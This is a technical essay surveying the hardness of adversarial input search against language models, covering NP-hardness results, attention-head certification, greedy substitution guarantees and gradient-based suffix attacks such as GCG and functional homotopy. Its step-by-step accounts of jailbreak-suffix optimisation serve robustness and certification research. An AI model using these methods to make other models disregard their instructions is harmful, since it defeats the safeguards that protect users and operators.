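Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, proved a hardness result for language model inputs before Yu and colleagues did. Their construction is simpler, using a network with one hidden layer instead of a transformer. The network has one 0-or-1 input for each variable of a 3-SAT formula. A variable contributes its value x to a clause, and its negation contributes 1 − x. The network adds the three contributions in each clause, caps each sum at 1, and outputs the negative of their total. For a formula with k clauses, the output is −k exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula.

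Wang and colleagues call the result "model-agnostic" because they assume nothing about the architecture. They extend it from the small network to language models by arguing informally that such a network could be part of a language model if nothing restricts the embedding or output layers. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient method that works for every conceivable model, but transformers could still be an easy special case. Yu and colleagues rule out that possibility by constructing an actual transformer that generates text token by token. They still choose its weights to fit the formula, and its vocabulary grows with the number of variables and clauses.

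### Is discreteness the cause?

The search problem in Wang and colleagues' network is hard because the inputs are discrete. If the inputs could be fractions, setting every one to 1/2 would make each clause add up to 1.5, which the cutoff reduces to 1, so the output would be −k for every formula, satisfiable or not. The relaxed problem is therefore trivial to solve, but its solution doesn't show whether the formula is satisfiable. For example, three variables allow eight different clauses, and any assignment makes exactly one of them false. For the formula with all eight, the lowest output on discrete inputs is −7, while the relaxed problem gives −8.

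The search can be hard even for a much simpler model. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) considers an embedding that adds up the vectors of the tokens in a text. Deciding whether a short prefix can raise the sum's cosine similarity to a target above a given threshold is NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from the problem of choosing numbers that add up to a given total.

Discreteness alone does not make the search hard. Suppose a text had 20 positions like the one in the three-token example, and the total loss were the sum of 20 separate losses, one for each position. There would be 3²⁰ texts, about 3.5 billion, but 60 evaluations would find the worst, because the best choice at each position is o regardless of the others. Such a loss is called separable. If the loss also contained a product of one position's x and another's y, the best token at either position could depend on the other.

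Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows that a single attention head has almost this structure. An attention head works from one position, the query, and gives every position j a score sⱼ that depends on the query's token and on the token at j. It then outputs a weighted average. Let hⱼ be the part of position j's contribution that matters for the quantity under study. The output is

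φ = (sum of e^(sⱼ) hⱼ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ)).

Suppose first that the query's token is fixed. The output is a ratio, so the positions don't separate immediately. But the denominator is always positive, so φ exceeds a number λ exactly when

sum of e^(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0.

Each term now depends on one token only. For a given λ, the attacker can choose the best candidate at each position separately, add up the terms, and see whether the total is positive. A small invented case has a fixed query position and two others with two candidates each:

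| Position | Candidate | eˢ | h | Term for λ = 2 | Term for λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | fixed | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2.5 |
| 1 | A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | B | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | D | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

For λ = 2 the best terms add up to 1, so some text gives an output above 2. For λ = 2.5 they add up to −0.5, so no text exceeds 2.5. Repeatedly halving the interval converges to 7/3, the output for A and C. The procedure gives both an exact attack and an exact certificate.

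If the query's token can vary too, the attacker repeats the procedure for each candidate query token. With 20 positions, including the query, and nine candidates at each, testing one value of λ requires computing 1,548 terms. Halving the interval 30 times narrows it to about a billionth of its starting width. The whole search therefore computes about 46,000 terms, whereas an exhaustive search would evaluate 10¹⁹ texts.

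### The query–key product

The list of candidates for the query has to be short for this to work. Ataei also considers boxes, where each coordinate of a token's vector may vary freely within its own limits, and proves that the worst case is then NP-hard with only two tokens, one of them the query. The difficulty comes from the score, which multiplies coordinates of the query by coordinates of the other token, the key. Let u be the query's free coordinates and v the key's, all between −1 and 1, and suppose that the head's weights give the score

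u₁v₁ + u₁v₂ + u₂v₁ − u₂v₂.

The score is linear in u when v is fixed, and linear in v when u is fixed, so some choice of −1 or 1 for every coordinate reaches the maximum. Each term is then −1 or 1, and the product of the terms is always −1, so at least one term is negative and the score cannot exceed 2. The best value for each coordinate depends on the values of the others.

With many coordinates, such products can encode maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Ataei's construction fixes the values hⱼ at 1 and 0, so the output rises with the score. An efficient method for finding the highest output would therefore solve maximum cut efficiently.

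The problem stays hard even when a small error is allowed. One theorem covers heads of this kind whose score can range over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. For instance, a score that ranges from −1 to 1 moves the key's attention weight between 27% and 73%. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can give an upper bound within 1/200 of the output's range for every such head, because it would approximate maximum cut more closely than is possible in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't rule out an efficient method that always comes within, for example, 10%. Under the Unique Games Conjecture, a stronger unproved assumption, no efficient algorithm can estimate even the highest score to within a factor of less than about 1.68.

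The results for one head are:

| What may vary | Exact worst case |
|---|---|
| The scores, each within its own interval, with fixed values | Easy: sort the positions by value and raise the scores of the top ones |
| All tokens except the query, in lists, boxes or ellipsoids | Easy: the positions separate |
| All tokens, each from a list | Easy: try every candidate for the query |
| The query and one key, in boxes | NP-hard |
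| The same, with a score range between 1.12 and 2 | No efficient upper bound within 1/200 of the output range for every head, unless P = NP |

Ataei concludes that discreteness is not the source of hardness. This is right for one head, but the comparison between lists and boxes can mislead, because the attacker in the hard construction still faces a discrete choice even though the box is continuous. The maximum lies at a corner of the box, and a box with d free coordinates has 2ᵈ corners, far more options than a list would contain. A better explanation is that the search becomes hard when many choices affect one another and the attacker cannot try all the values of the choices that link the others.

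### Why the easy case does not survive depth

In a deep network, the first attention layer mixes information from several positions, so the vectors that enter the second layer are no longer the embeddings of single tokens. Changing one word can therefore change the scores and values at many positions. The sum in the λ test still has one term per position, but each term now depends on many words, and the best word for one term may be bad for another.

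Ataei's analysis covers one head and leaves depth to later work. Feng and Stiller had already identified one kind of deeper model in which the worst case remains easy to find. In these models, every layer before the single global head is local, so each position receives information only from a few neighbours. Two local layers with windows of three tokens make each key depend on five tokens. With nine choices per token, each group of five has 59,049 combinations, and a program can work along the text while keeping overlapping groups consistent. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the group, so the windows must stay short.

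A second head in the same layer breaks the method even with a fixed query. The output is then a sum of two ratios, A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂, and removing the denominators from the test leaves

A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − λB₁B₂ > 0.

Each of these letters is a sum over all positions, so the products link every position to every other. Feng and Stiller prove that exact certification is co-NP-complete in this case. However, their proof relies on telling apart outputs that may differ by an exponentially small amount. If a moderate error is acceptable, the problem becomes easy again for a fixed number of heads.

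That approach fails with two layers. Feng and Stiller show that certification is already co-NP-complete for two global attention layers with one head each, even with a fixed vocabulary and no exponentially small differences. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Certifying each head separately would not help much, because the worst input for one head is generally not the worst for the network.

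### Trained models and typical instances

NP-hardness doesn't show that any particular instance is hard, and the transformers in these proofs have hand-picked weights that no training run produced.

The search remains hard in principle even when the weights are fixed, as Feng and Stiller show by constructing a single such transformer. The prompt begins with a formula, the attacker chooses the rest, and the model checks the assignment as it generates text. A trained model could be in a similar position if it were instructed to mention lemon cake only when the user supplies an assignment that satisfies a given formula. The attacker could solve the formula, but might also find other text that makes the model disregard the instruction. Trained models often have such weaknesses, so an attack can be far easier than solving the formula, but a certificate has to rule out all of them.

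Yu and colleagues likewise note that their result applies only to globally optimal prompts, not to the local optima that gradient methods find in practice. The hardness therefore hinders defenders more than attackers.

Typical instances need a different theory, which usually studies random ones. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) describes a geometric obstacle in problems such as random versions of SAT, where any two good solutions are either very similar or very different. A search that changes a few variables at a time then cannot move gradually from one group of solutions to another. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) finds the same obstacle in one-layer networks with random weights, where the task is to find two different inputs of −1s and 1s that give the same output. These results suggest that discrete search over a network's inputs can be hard on typical instances as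 well as contrived ones. But training makes a language model's weights far from random, so these results don't settle how hard it is to find the model's worst text.

Ataei tested the search on trained weights, making small continuous changes to the vectors that enter each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. With the query fixed, gradient ascent from several starting points found the exact worst case, up to tiny numerical errors, in all 2,880 test cases. When the query also varied, there was no exact answer to compare against, but the median gap between Ataei's certificate and the best input found was 0.9% of the output's range for the smallest changes and 9.8% for changes ten times as large. This is some evidence that the search can be much easier on a real model's heads than in the hardest cases, at least for one head at a time and for changes probably far smaller than replacing a word.

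## When greedy search has a guarantee

Most word-substitution attacks use greedy search. They try every one-word replacement, keep the one that raises the loss most, and repeat from the new text. For 20 words with eight alternatives each and at most four changes, this takes 592 model evaluations, compared with about 20 million for exhaustive search. Greedy search can miss the text with the highest loss, but for some loss functions a theorem limits how much lower the loss of its result can be.

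### Substitution as a choice of changes

The theorem is about functions of sets, so we describe each text by the set of changes that produces it from the original. A change is a position and the word to put there. The 20-word text has 160 possible changes, and the empty set gives the original text. An allowed set contains at most one change per position, a constraint called a partition matroid. Liu and colleagues use this formulation.

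Let f(S) be the amount by which the changes in S raise the loss above that of the original text, so that f is 0 for the empty set. The function is monotone if an extra change never lowers it. It is submodular if a change gains no more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one:

```
f(S + e) − f(S)  ≥  f(T + e) − f(T)    whenever T contains S and e is not in T
```

This property is also called diminishing returns. A classifier that scored a review only by its harshest word would have it, because a second harsh word would change the score only if it were harsher than the first, and then only by the difference.

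### Why greedy search reaches 63%

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, studied the case where the only constraint is a maximum of m changes. If f is monotone and submodular, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value.

The proof bounds the gap between greedy search's current value and the best value. Suppose we added all m changes in the best set to the current set. By monotonicity, the result would be at least as good as the best set, so the changes would together close the gap. By diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them must close at least 1/m of the gap. Greedy search picks a change that is at least as good. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/m of the gap, and m steps leave at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of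 the original gap, which is always below 1/e. With m = 4, at most 32% of the original gap remains.

### One change per position

The proof fails when positions have several alternatives, because greedy search may already have filled the position where the best change would go. Suppose that position 1 has alternatives a and b, and position 2 has one alternative, c. Alone, a raises the loss by 1.01, and b and c raise it by 1 each. Together, b and c raise it by 2, but c adds nothing after a. Greedy search picks a first and ends with an increase of 1.01, about half of the best possible increase.

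Under these assumptions, greedy search reaches at least half the best value. Each change in the best set was still available when greedy search chose a change for the same position, so it offered no larger gain than greedy search's choice did. By diminishing returns, it offers no larger gain at the end either. Adding the whole best set to greedy search's final set would therefore gain at most as much as greedy search has already gained, so the best value is at most twice the greedy one. The combined set may contain two words for one position, so this argument requires f to be defined for such sets. The guarantee remains 1/2 if there is also a cap on the total number of changes.

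Liu and colleagues state that plain greedy search guarantees a 1 − 1/e fraction of the optimal value under this constraint, but Filmus and Ward (2012), in *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search*, give the known guarantee as 1/2. More elaborate algorithms reach 1 − 1/e. One works with fractional choices and rounds them at the end. Filmus and Ward's method swaps one element at a time and scores each set by the average value it keeps when some of its elements are randomly removed. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e unless P = NP.

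Real substitutions often lower the loss, as p and q do in the three-token example, so f is rarely monotone. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) measures how close f is to monotone with a ratio r, the smallest fraction of its value that a set can keep after further additions. If f is never negative, the guarantee for greedy search is r/2. For example, if later changes can remove at most 20% of the value, r is 0.8 and the guarantee is 40%. If they can remove all of it, greedy search has no guarantee, but *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (2026) presents a different algorithm that still guarantees about 40%.

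### Networks with diminishing returns

Lei and colleagues choose positions instead of individual changes. They define f(S) as the highest output the attacker can reach when each word at a position in S can be kept or replaced with any of its alternatives, and all other words stay fixed. This function is monotone because allowing another word to change can't lower the maximum. The only constraint is a cap on the number of positions, so 1 − 1/e is the right constant if f is also submodular. But evaluating f once may itself require a search, and just four positions with nine choices each give 6,561 combinations.

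They then state that f is submodular for two kinds of network. The first is a simplified convolutional network, in which each of several filters computes a number from every short window of words. The network keeps each filter's highest response anywhere in the text and outputs a weighted sum of these maxima. The theorem assumes that:

- the windows don't overlap;
- the weights in the final sum are not negative;
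- the network has no softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, and no dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network;
- no replacement lowers any filter's response.

A new word helps only by as much as it exceeds a filter's current maximum, and earlier changes can only have raised that maximum.

This argument works for one-word windows with one alternative per position, but the theorem as stated is too broad. In one counterexample, three filters are initially off and add 5, 5 and 6 to the output when switched on. Changing position 1 switches on filter 1, and changing position 2 switches on filter 2. Position 3 has two alternatives, one that switches on filters 1 and 2 and one that switches on filter 3. If only position 3 can change, the best output is 10. Allowing position 2 to change as well raises it to 11, a gain of 1. But if positions 1 and 3 can already change,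 allowing position 2 to change raises the best output from 11 to 16, a gain of 5.

Longer windows cause a separate problem, because two changes in the same window can have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a filter reads two words and responds only to the amount by which their combined score exceeds 1. If the score starts at 0 and each replacement adds 1, either replacement alone has no effect, but both together give a response of 1. The proof avoids this only by treating a whole window as a single unit. To cover single-word changes, it needs one-word windows, and a network with one-word windows ignores word order. If we go back to sets of individual changes, diminishing returns hold for one-word windows with any number of alternatives, but the guarantee for greedy search is then 1/2.

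The second network is recurrent, so it reads the words in order and updates a hidden state, here a single number, after each one. The theorem requires positive weights on the state and the output, and an activation function that never decreases and is concave, meaning its slope never increases. For example, suppose the function equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, and the state starts at 0. If two replacements each add 0.7, the first raises the output by 0.7 and the second by only 0.3. This theorem holds with several alternatives per position, because the highest-scoring word at each position is the best one whatever words fill the other positions. For the same reason, an attacker without a cap on changes needs no search.

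A modern transformer violates nearly all of these conditions. Its weights have both signs, it represents each position by thousands of numbers, and its usual activation functions aren't concave. The query–key products in attention are probably the most serious violation. If a query coordinate and the matching key coordinate both start at 0, and separate changes raise each to 1, their product stays at 0 after either change alone and becomes 1 after both.

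The missing softmax doesn't change which words greedy search chooses, because a higher score always means a higher probability. But the guarantee would apply only to the score, since the probability may not have diminishing returns even when the score does. For example, with two classes, if each of two changes raises the score of the wrong class by 2, from −4 to −2 to 0, its probability rises from 1.8% to 11.9% to 50%, so the second gain is nearly four times the first.

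### Two changes that only work together

The simplest failure needs two positions with one alternative each:

| Changes made | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Either one | −1 |
| Both | 3 |

Greedy search tries each change alone, finds that either one lowers the loss from 0 to −1, and stops at 0. Making both changes raises the loss to 3, so the second change adds 4 after the first, although alone it lowers the loss by 1. Under diminishing returns, the second change could add at most −1, and the loss with both changes could be at most −2. Greedy search would still stop at 0 if the loss with both changes were 3,000, so its result can fall short of the best loss by any amount. Lei and colleagues' function over positions isn't submodular here either, because allowing a change at one position adds 0 and allowing a change at the second as well adds 3.

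Keeping a fixed number of candidates can help greedy search, but it doesn't guarantee the optimum. The method in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) goes through the positions in turn and combines every text found so far with every substitute at the next position. This finds the optimum, but the number of texts grows exponentially with the number of positions, so the practical version keeps only the K best texts and loses the guarantee. With K = 2 it would solve the example above, but it would fail if it visited a third position between those two where a change always adds 0.5 to the loss. After the third position, the four texts would have losses of 0, 0.5, −1 and −0.5, and the method would discard both texts that contain the first substitution in the best pair.

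### Measured violations and local search

Liu and colleagues found increasing returns in BERT trained on film reviews, with the predicted probability of "negative" as the objective. Substituting "get" raised that probability by 2.92 millionths in the original text, but by 4.77 millionths once "cinema" had also been substituted. Softmax alone doesn't explain this, because the logarithm of the probability also rose more in the second case, by 0.165 instead of 0.113. These increases are tiny, but only one of the 300 texts they sampled, 100 each for a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT, had a submodular objective. A single violation is enough to fail this test, so the count shows that exact submodularity is rare, but not how large the violations are.

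Their alternative is local search. At each step, it tries every new change, every restoration of an original word, and every exchange of one change for another. It applies the move that raises the objective most, and stops when no move raises it. At the end it also checks the complement, the set of all changes it did not make, if that set is allowed. In the two-position example no single move helps, but the complement of the empty set is the winning pair, so the method returns 3. If either position had a second alternative, even a useless one, the complement would contain two changes at that position and would not be allowed, so the method would return 0.

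Local search had a higher success rate than the original search method in 25 of 26 tested combinations of attack, dataset and model. Against BERT on single-sentence film reviews, with at most a quarter of the words changed, local search succeeded on 92.9% of texts, compared with 78.6% for TextFooler's search. However, it used 614 model calls per text instead of 128. Plain greedy search, which only adds changes, consistently did worse than local search. These success rates include attacks that change the text's meaning, so they are useful only for comparing search methods.

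The guarantee is weaker than these results. For a submodular f, Liu and colleagues prove that either the local optimum or its complement reaches at least 1/3 of the best value. They raise this to 1/2 when some position has more than two alternatives, by assigning the value 0 to every illegal set. But that assignment violates submodularity. If a, b and c compete for one position and a alone is worth 1, adding c to {a} lowers the value from 1 to 0, while adding c to {a, b} leaves it at 0. The 1/2 bound still holds for monotone submodular functions because of an older result that Filmus and Ward cite.

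For other functions, Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the bound. The penalty is the worst violation found among pairs of changes, multiplied by a factor that depends on the sizes of the sets. With 160 possible changes, and local and best solutions of four changes each with none in common, the factor is 620, so a violation of 0.001 in probability lowers the bound by 0.62. For one review sentence, they calculated a bound close to 0.5, and local search came close to the optimum. But the calculation required enumerating every variant, which already gives the exact worst case.

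### Running greedy search anyway

Many attacks described as greedy don't run the algorithm in the theorem. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) blanks out each word once to score its importance, selects the top k positions, and then chooses a replacement for each. For 20 words, eight alternatives and k = 4, this takes 52 evaluations, compared with 592 for true greedy search. But the scores ignore overlap between words, so the method can fail even when f is submodular. If four positions each gain 1 through the same filter and four others each gain 0.9 through separate filters, it may choose the first four and gain 1 in total, while true greedy search would gain 3.7.

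Like any attack, either version gives a lower bound on the maximum, and the theorem would add an upper bound. If f were monotone and submodular, with one change allowed per position, a full greedy search that raised the loss by 0.3 would prove that no allowed text could raise it by more than 0.6. A failed attack would then certify safety. In the two-position example, the same reasoning would certify a maximum of 0 when the true maximum is 3. Since only one of 300 sampled objectives was submodular, a failed greedy attack on a real classifier does not certify that it is safe.

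Extra computation may be better used to test changes jointly. Lei and colleagues' attack uses gradients to select up to five words at a time and tries combinations of replacements for them. On business reviews, with at most 20% of the words changed, it succeeded 55.9% of the time, compared with 45.0% for greedy search one word at a time. Dropout may explain part of the difference, because they left it on during the attack and its noise can hide the effect of a single word. For the 20-word text, testing every pair of changes would take 12,160 evaluations. This would find any pair like the one in the example, but could miss three changes that only work together.

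## Using gradients to choose token swaps

Greedy search tries every single-token swap, which is impractical for a 20-token suffix with 2.6 million possible swaps. Most suffix searches therefore use the gradient at the current text to choose a small sample of swaps to evaluate at each step. One gradient gives an estimate of every swap's effect, though often a poor one.

### The first-order score

Let e be the embedding of the token now at some position, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to e. Close to e, the loss is approximately linear:

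```
Loss(e′)  ≈  Loss(e) + g · (e′ − e)
```

The last term is the first-order score, which predicts the change in loss as the dot product of the gradient and the change in embedding (new minus old).

Differentiating with respect to the one-hot vector gives the same predicted change in loss as differentiating with respect to the embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for token v is g · e_v, where g is the gradient with respect to the input embedding and e_v is v's embedding. Swapping token a for token b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1, so the predicted change is g · e_b − g · e_a. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents the switch from one-hot to embedding gradients as part of one method's advantage over another, but the switch does not affect the predicted change.

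The term g · e is the same for every candidate at a given position, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking. A search that compares swaps at different positions has to subtract it, because it varies between positions.

Scoring the swaps takes little computation once the gradient is known. For a model the size of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, scoring all 2.6 million swaps takes about 21 billion multiplications, compared with about 70 billion to run the model on a single token.

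### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the score to attack a classifier that reads news articles character by character. A flip replaces one character with another. An insertion or deletion counts as a series of flips, because it shifts the rest of the word. To combine several changes, the method keeps the ten best altered texts at each step, computes a new gradient for each, and ranks the extended texts by the sum of their estimated gains. Ten flips take about 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the model. Computing the gains exactly in the same search would take 1.4 million evaluations on a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet.

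The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters and needed about 4% on average. In one article about a township's centenary, changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" switched the classifier's label from World to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence. Attacking by changing words was harder, and with limits meant to preserve meaning, the method found one- or two-word attacks on only 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier got right.

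Ebrahimi and colleagues also used the score for the inner maximization of adversarial training. As a shortcut, they computed one gradient per article and applied the best flips for 20% of its characters at once, ignoring how the flips affect one another. Training on these texts cut the full attack's success rate from 98% to 69%, while training on small perturbations of the character embeddings cut it only to 87%. At least in this small model, a crude search over real text worked better for the inner maximization than a search over points that correspond to no text.

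Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single short sequence that works in front of any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, so the score estimated the change in the average loss. For each position, they used the score only to pick the top candidates, then computed the actual loss on the batch to decide which to keep. Three words placed in front of positive film reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%.

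In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the same search constructively, to find words that make a language model perform a task without further training. To classify film reviews with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, they added a few free tokens after the review and asked the model to fill in a blank. At each step they picked one free position, shortlisted between 10 and 100 tokens by score, and tested each on a separate batch of reviews. The resulting prompt added the incoherent phrase "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", but it reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a prompt they wrote by hand.

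Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, differs from AutoPrompt in what they call a "seemingly minor change". It considers swaps at all positions in every step instead of choosing a position in advance. With common settings for a 20-token suffix, a step goes as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward once to get the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best scores.
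3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlists. Each swap changes one position.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 resulting texts and compute its exact loss.
5. Apply the best of these swaps and return to step 1.

With the Llama 3 vocabulary, the shortlists contain 5,120 of the 2.6 million swaps, and the batch covers at most a tenth of those. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass for the gradient and 512 forward passes for the candidates. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Faster-GCG* that a typical run of 500 steps therefore makes 256,000 exact evaluations. Nearly all the computation goes into checking candidates, which is necessary because the gradient does not reliably identify good swaps.

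### A wrong prediction in the three-token example

The loss in the running example is L(x, y) = xy + x − 0.75x² − 0.25y. Its gradient is (y + 1 − 1.5x, x − 0.25), which at the original token o = (0, 0) equals (1, −0.25). The scores for the two possible swaps are easy to check against the exact losses:

| Swap | Predicted change | Effect of curvature | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o to p = (2, 0) | +2 | −0.75 × 2² = −3 | −1 |
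| o to q = (0, 2) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The score is exactly right for q but badly wrong for p. It ranks p first, although p has the lowest loss of the three tokens. A search that followed the score would replace o with p and lower the loss, when the goal is to raise it.

The error comes from curvature. Along the line from o to p, the loss at distance t is t − 0.75t², while the score predicts t. At t = 0.1 the prediction is 0.1, close to the true loss of 0.0925. The true loss peaks at t = 2/3 and falls below zero after t = 4/3, but the prediction keeps rising. From o to q the loss is linear, so the prediction is exact at any distance.

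*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this. If the slope of the loss can change by at most K per unit of distance, the true loss can fall short of the prediction by at most K/2 times the squared distance. In the example, K is 2, so the shortfall is at most the squared distance. Even in the best possible direction, a swap is certain to help only if the new token is within about 1.03 units of o, but p and q are both 2 units away.

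GCG would find the error in step 4, since it computes the exact losses of p and q. In Li and colleagues' pseudocode, the loop then applies the best swap in the batch even if that swap increases the loss, so the search would move back and forth between o and q indefinitely. Moving to a worse text can help a search leave a local optimum, but the program then has to store the best text it has visited.

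### How accurate the ranking is

Wang and colleagues, who proved one of the hardness results for language model inputs, also showed that the token with the best GCG score exactly solves the linearized problem at its position. How useful the score is therefore depends on how well the linearization fits real models, which three groups have measured in different ways.

Li and colleagues ran GCG for 100 steps with a one-token suffix. At every tenth step, they took the 64 tokens with the best scores and ranked them both by score and by the loss each produced. Over the resulting 640 samples, the agreement between the two rankings was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so the order of tokens within the shortlist was close to random.

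The test only covered tokens on the shortlist, so it does not show whether the shortlist itself is better than a random selection. The 640 samples may also provide less information than 640 independent samples would. A one-token suffix tends to take few different values in 100 steps, so some of the ten shortlists may be largely the same.

Wang and colleagues tested how well the gradient ranks token swaps across the whole vocabulary. For each of 20 requests, they substituted every token (32,000 in three of the models and 128,256 in Llama 3) at four suffix positions and recorded the exact loss. They then measured how much the ranking by exact loss overlaps with the gradient's ranking. The gradient scored between 0.503 and 0.517, compared with about 0.50 for a random ranking. They report that the same measure typically exceeds 0.90 for image models.

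They conclude that gradients are only marginally better than chance, but GCG uses only the gradient's top 256 tokens, which barely affect the measure they used. It averages the overlap between the two lists' top d tokens over many depths d. Two random orderings of N tokens share on average a fraction d/N of their top d, so a random score of 0.50 means that the average depth was about half the vocabulary. If all depths count equally, a ranking of 32,000 tokens with a perfect top 256 and a random order below that would score only about 0.535. The results do show that the gradient is almost uninformative about typical tokens, but they don't show how good its top choices are.

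In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) looked at that more directly on a harmless task, searching for short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal vectors that responds to some pattern, such as words for small amounts. For 50 features, they returned to the texts GCG had visited, drew 64 new swaps for each text from the 1,024 best-scored tokens, and recorded which swaps raised the activation.

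Swaps ranked near the top of the 1,024 were only slightly more likely to help than those ranked lower, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. When tokens were drawn uniformly from the entire vocabulary instead, improvements were more common among the better-scored ones. The ranking therefore provides some information, mostly about where the occasional large gains are.

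The score also systematically missed some useful swaps. Cardoso and colleagues sampled another 64 swaps per text from the model's predictions for the token at that position. Many of these swaps raised the activation even though the gradient ranked them near the bottom of the vocabulary. The tokens in the lowest ranks were mostly punctuation and formatting marks. Their method therefore makes half its changes by gradient and half by sampling from the model's predictions, and it starts from several texts that it builds up token by token. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of 486 features, though the better starting texts probably explain part of that. In a separate test, GCG runs from an identical starting text typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the highest activation found in a large collection of ordinary text.

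These findings are compatible. The ranking within the shortlist is nearly uninformative, and the correlation across the whole vocabulary is very weak, but the best-scored tokens still include more of the large improvements than a random selection would.

### Correcting for distance and direction

Since the error can grow with distance, one remedy is to prefer nearby tokens. Li and colleagues subtract from each predicted improvement a penalty proportional to the distance between the two embeddings. In the one-token test, this simple change raised the agreement between predicted and actual ranks from 0.044 to 0.285, which is a large gain but still far from a reliable ranking. In their printed algorithm, the penalty only reorders a shortlist already selected by the plain score, so it cannot recover a good nearby token that the plain score left out.

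Faster-GCG, their full method, makes two other changes. It samples mainly from the top of the reordered shortlist instead of uniformly, and it never evaluates the same suffix twice. In a check of ordinary GCG, 5.9% of evaluations had gone to suffixes already tried. They tested the changes on Llama 2 with 64 exact evaluations per step, where lower final losses are better:

| Distance penalty | Sampling favours top ranks | Repeats excluded | Final loss |
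|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no (ordinary GCG) | 0.350 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.347 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.309 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.563 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.268 |

The second row supports the low agreement figure. Favouring the top of the plain ranking gained almost nothing, as one would expect if the order is nearly random. Favouring the top helped when the distance penalty was included. The method in the fourth row did worse than ordinary GCG, presumably because a search that always samples from the top of the list keeps proposing the same suffixes unless something stops it.

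Wu and colleagues apply a hard limit instead of a penalty. They look for glitch tokens, rare vocabulary entries that a model can't repeat when asked. They first discard tokens that don't survive decoding and re-encoding. From a starting token, their search considers only the 32 nearest tokens in embedding space. It estimates how uncertain each would make the model, then evaluates the best eight exactly. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it proposed were glitch tokens, compared with 554 for the best earlier method. Results generally got worse as they enlarged the neighbourhood.

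They attribute this to the linear estimate being more accurate at short range. But earlier work they cite found that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, so staying near one glitch token is a good way to find others even if the gradient contributes nothing. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the score than it first appears.

Xu and colleagues object instead that ranking tokens by dot product mixes direction with step size, because the dot product is the length of the gradient times the length of the step times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the gradient has length 1. A token 3 units away with a cosine of 0.4 scores 1.2, while a token 1 unit away with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9. GCG ranks the first token higher, although most of that step is perpendicular to the gradient. Xu and colleagues therefore shortlist tokens by cosine alone, then use the dot product to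 choose among them.

In their test on Llama 2, this reduced the average number of steps from 687 to 620 and raised the success rate from 55% to 65%, with the same sampling rule. The success rates in that comparison are all multiples of 5%, which suggests the test used about 20 requests, so the difference may be only two requests.

The objection to mixing direction and length is also less fundamental than it sounds, because it holds only when the loss is curved. If the loss were linear, the part of a step perpendicular to the gradient would do no harm, and the longer step would be better. The cosine filter does not exclude distant tokens that are well aligned, and the second stage favours longer steps among the tokens that pass.

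Neither correction helps in the three-token example. The tokens p and q are equally far from o, so a distance penalty lowers both scores by the same amount. The direction filter also favors p, because the step to p has a cosine of 0.97 with the gradient, compared with −0.24 for the step to q. Only the curvature along each step distinguishes them, and for a large model, calculating that for one swap generally takes more compute than running the model on the changed text.

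### Changing the model instead of the text

Wang and colleagues avoid token gradients. Their method, functional homotopy, instead applies gradient descent to the model's weights, which also affect the loss. Gradient descent works well on the weights, even where it works badly on tokens, because the weights are continuous. A homotopy is a continuous path from one problem to another. Here it leads from an altered model, for which the search is easy, back to the original.

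For the lemon-cake task from the first section, it works as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary suffix, such as 20 exclamation marks. Keep it fixed and train the model until it talks about lemon cake when it sees that suffix. Save the weights at many points along the way.
2. Begin with the last saved weights, for which the suffix already works.
3. Go back to slightly earlier weights. The suffix may now work less well, so repair it by trying random tokens at one position after another and keeping the best.
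4. Continue until the suffix works on the original weights.

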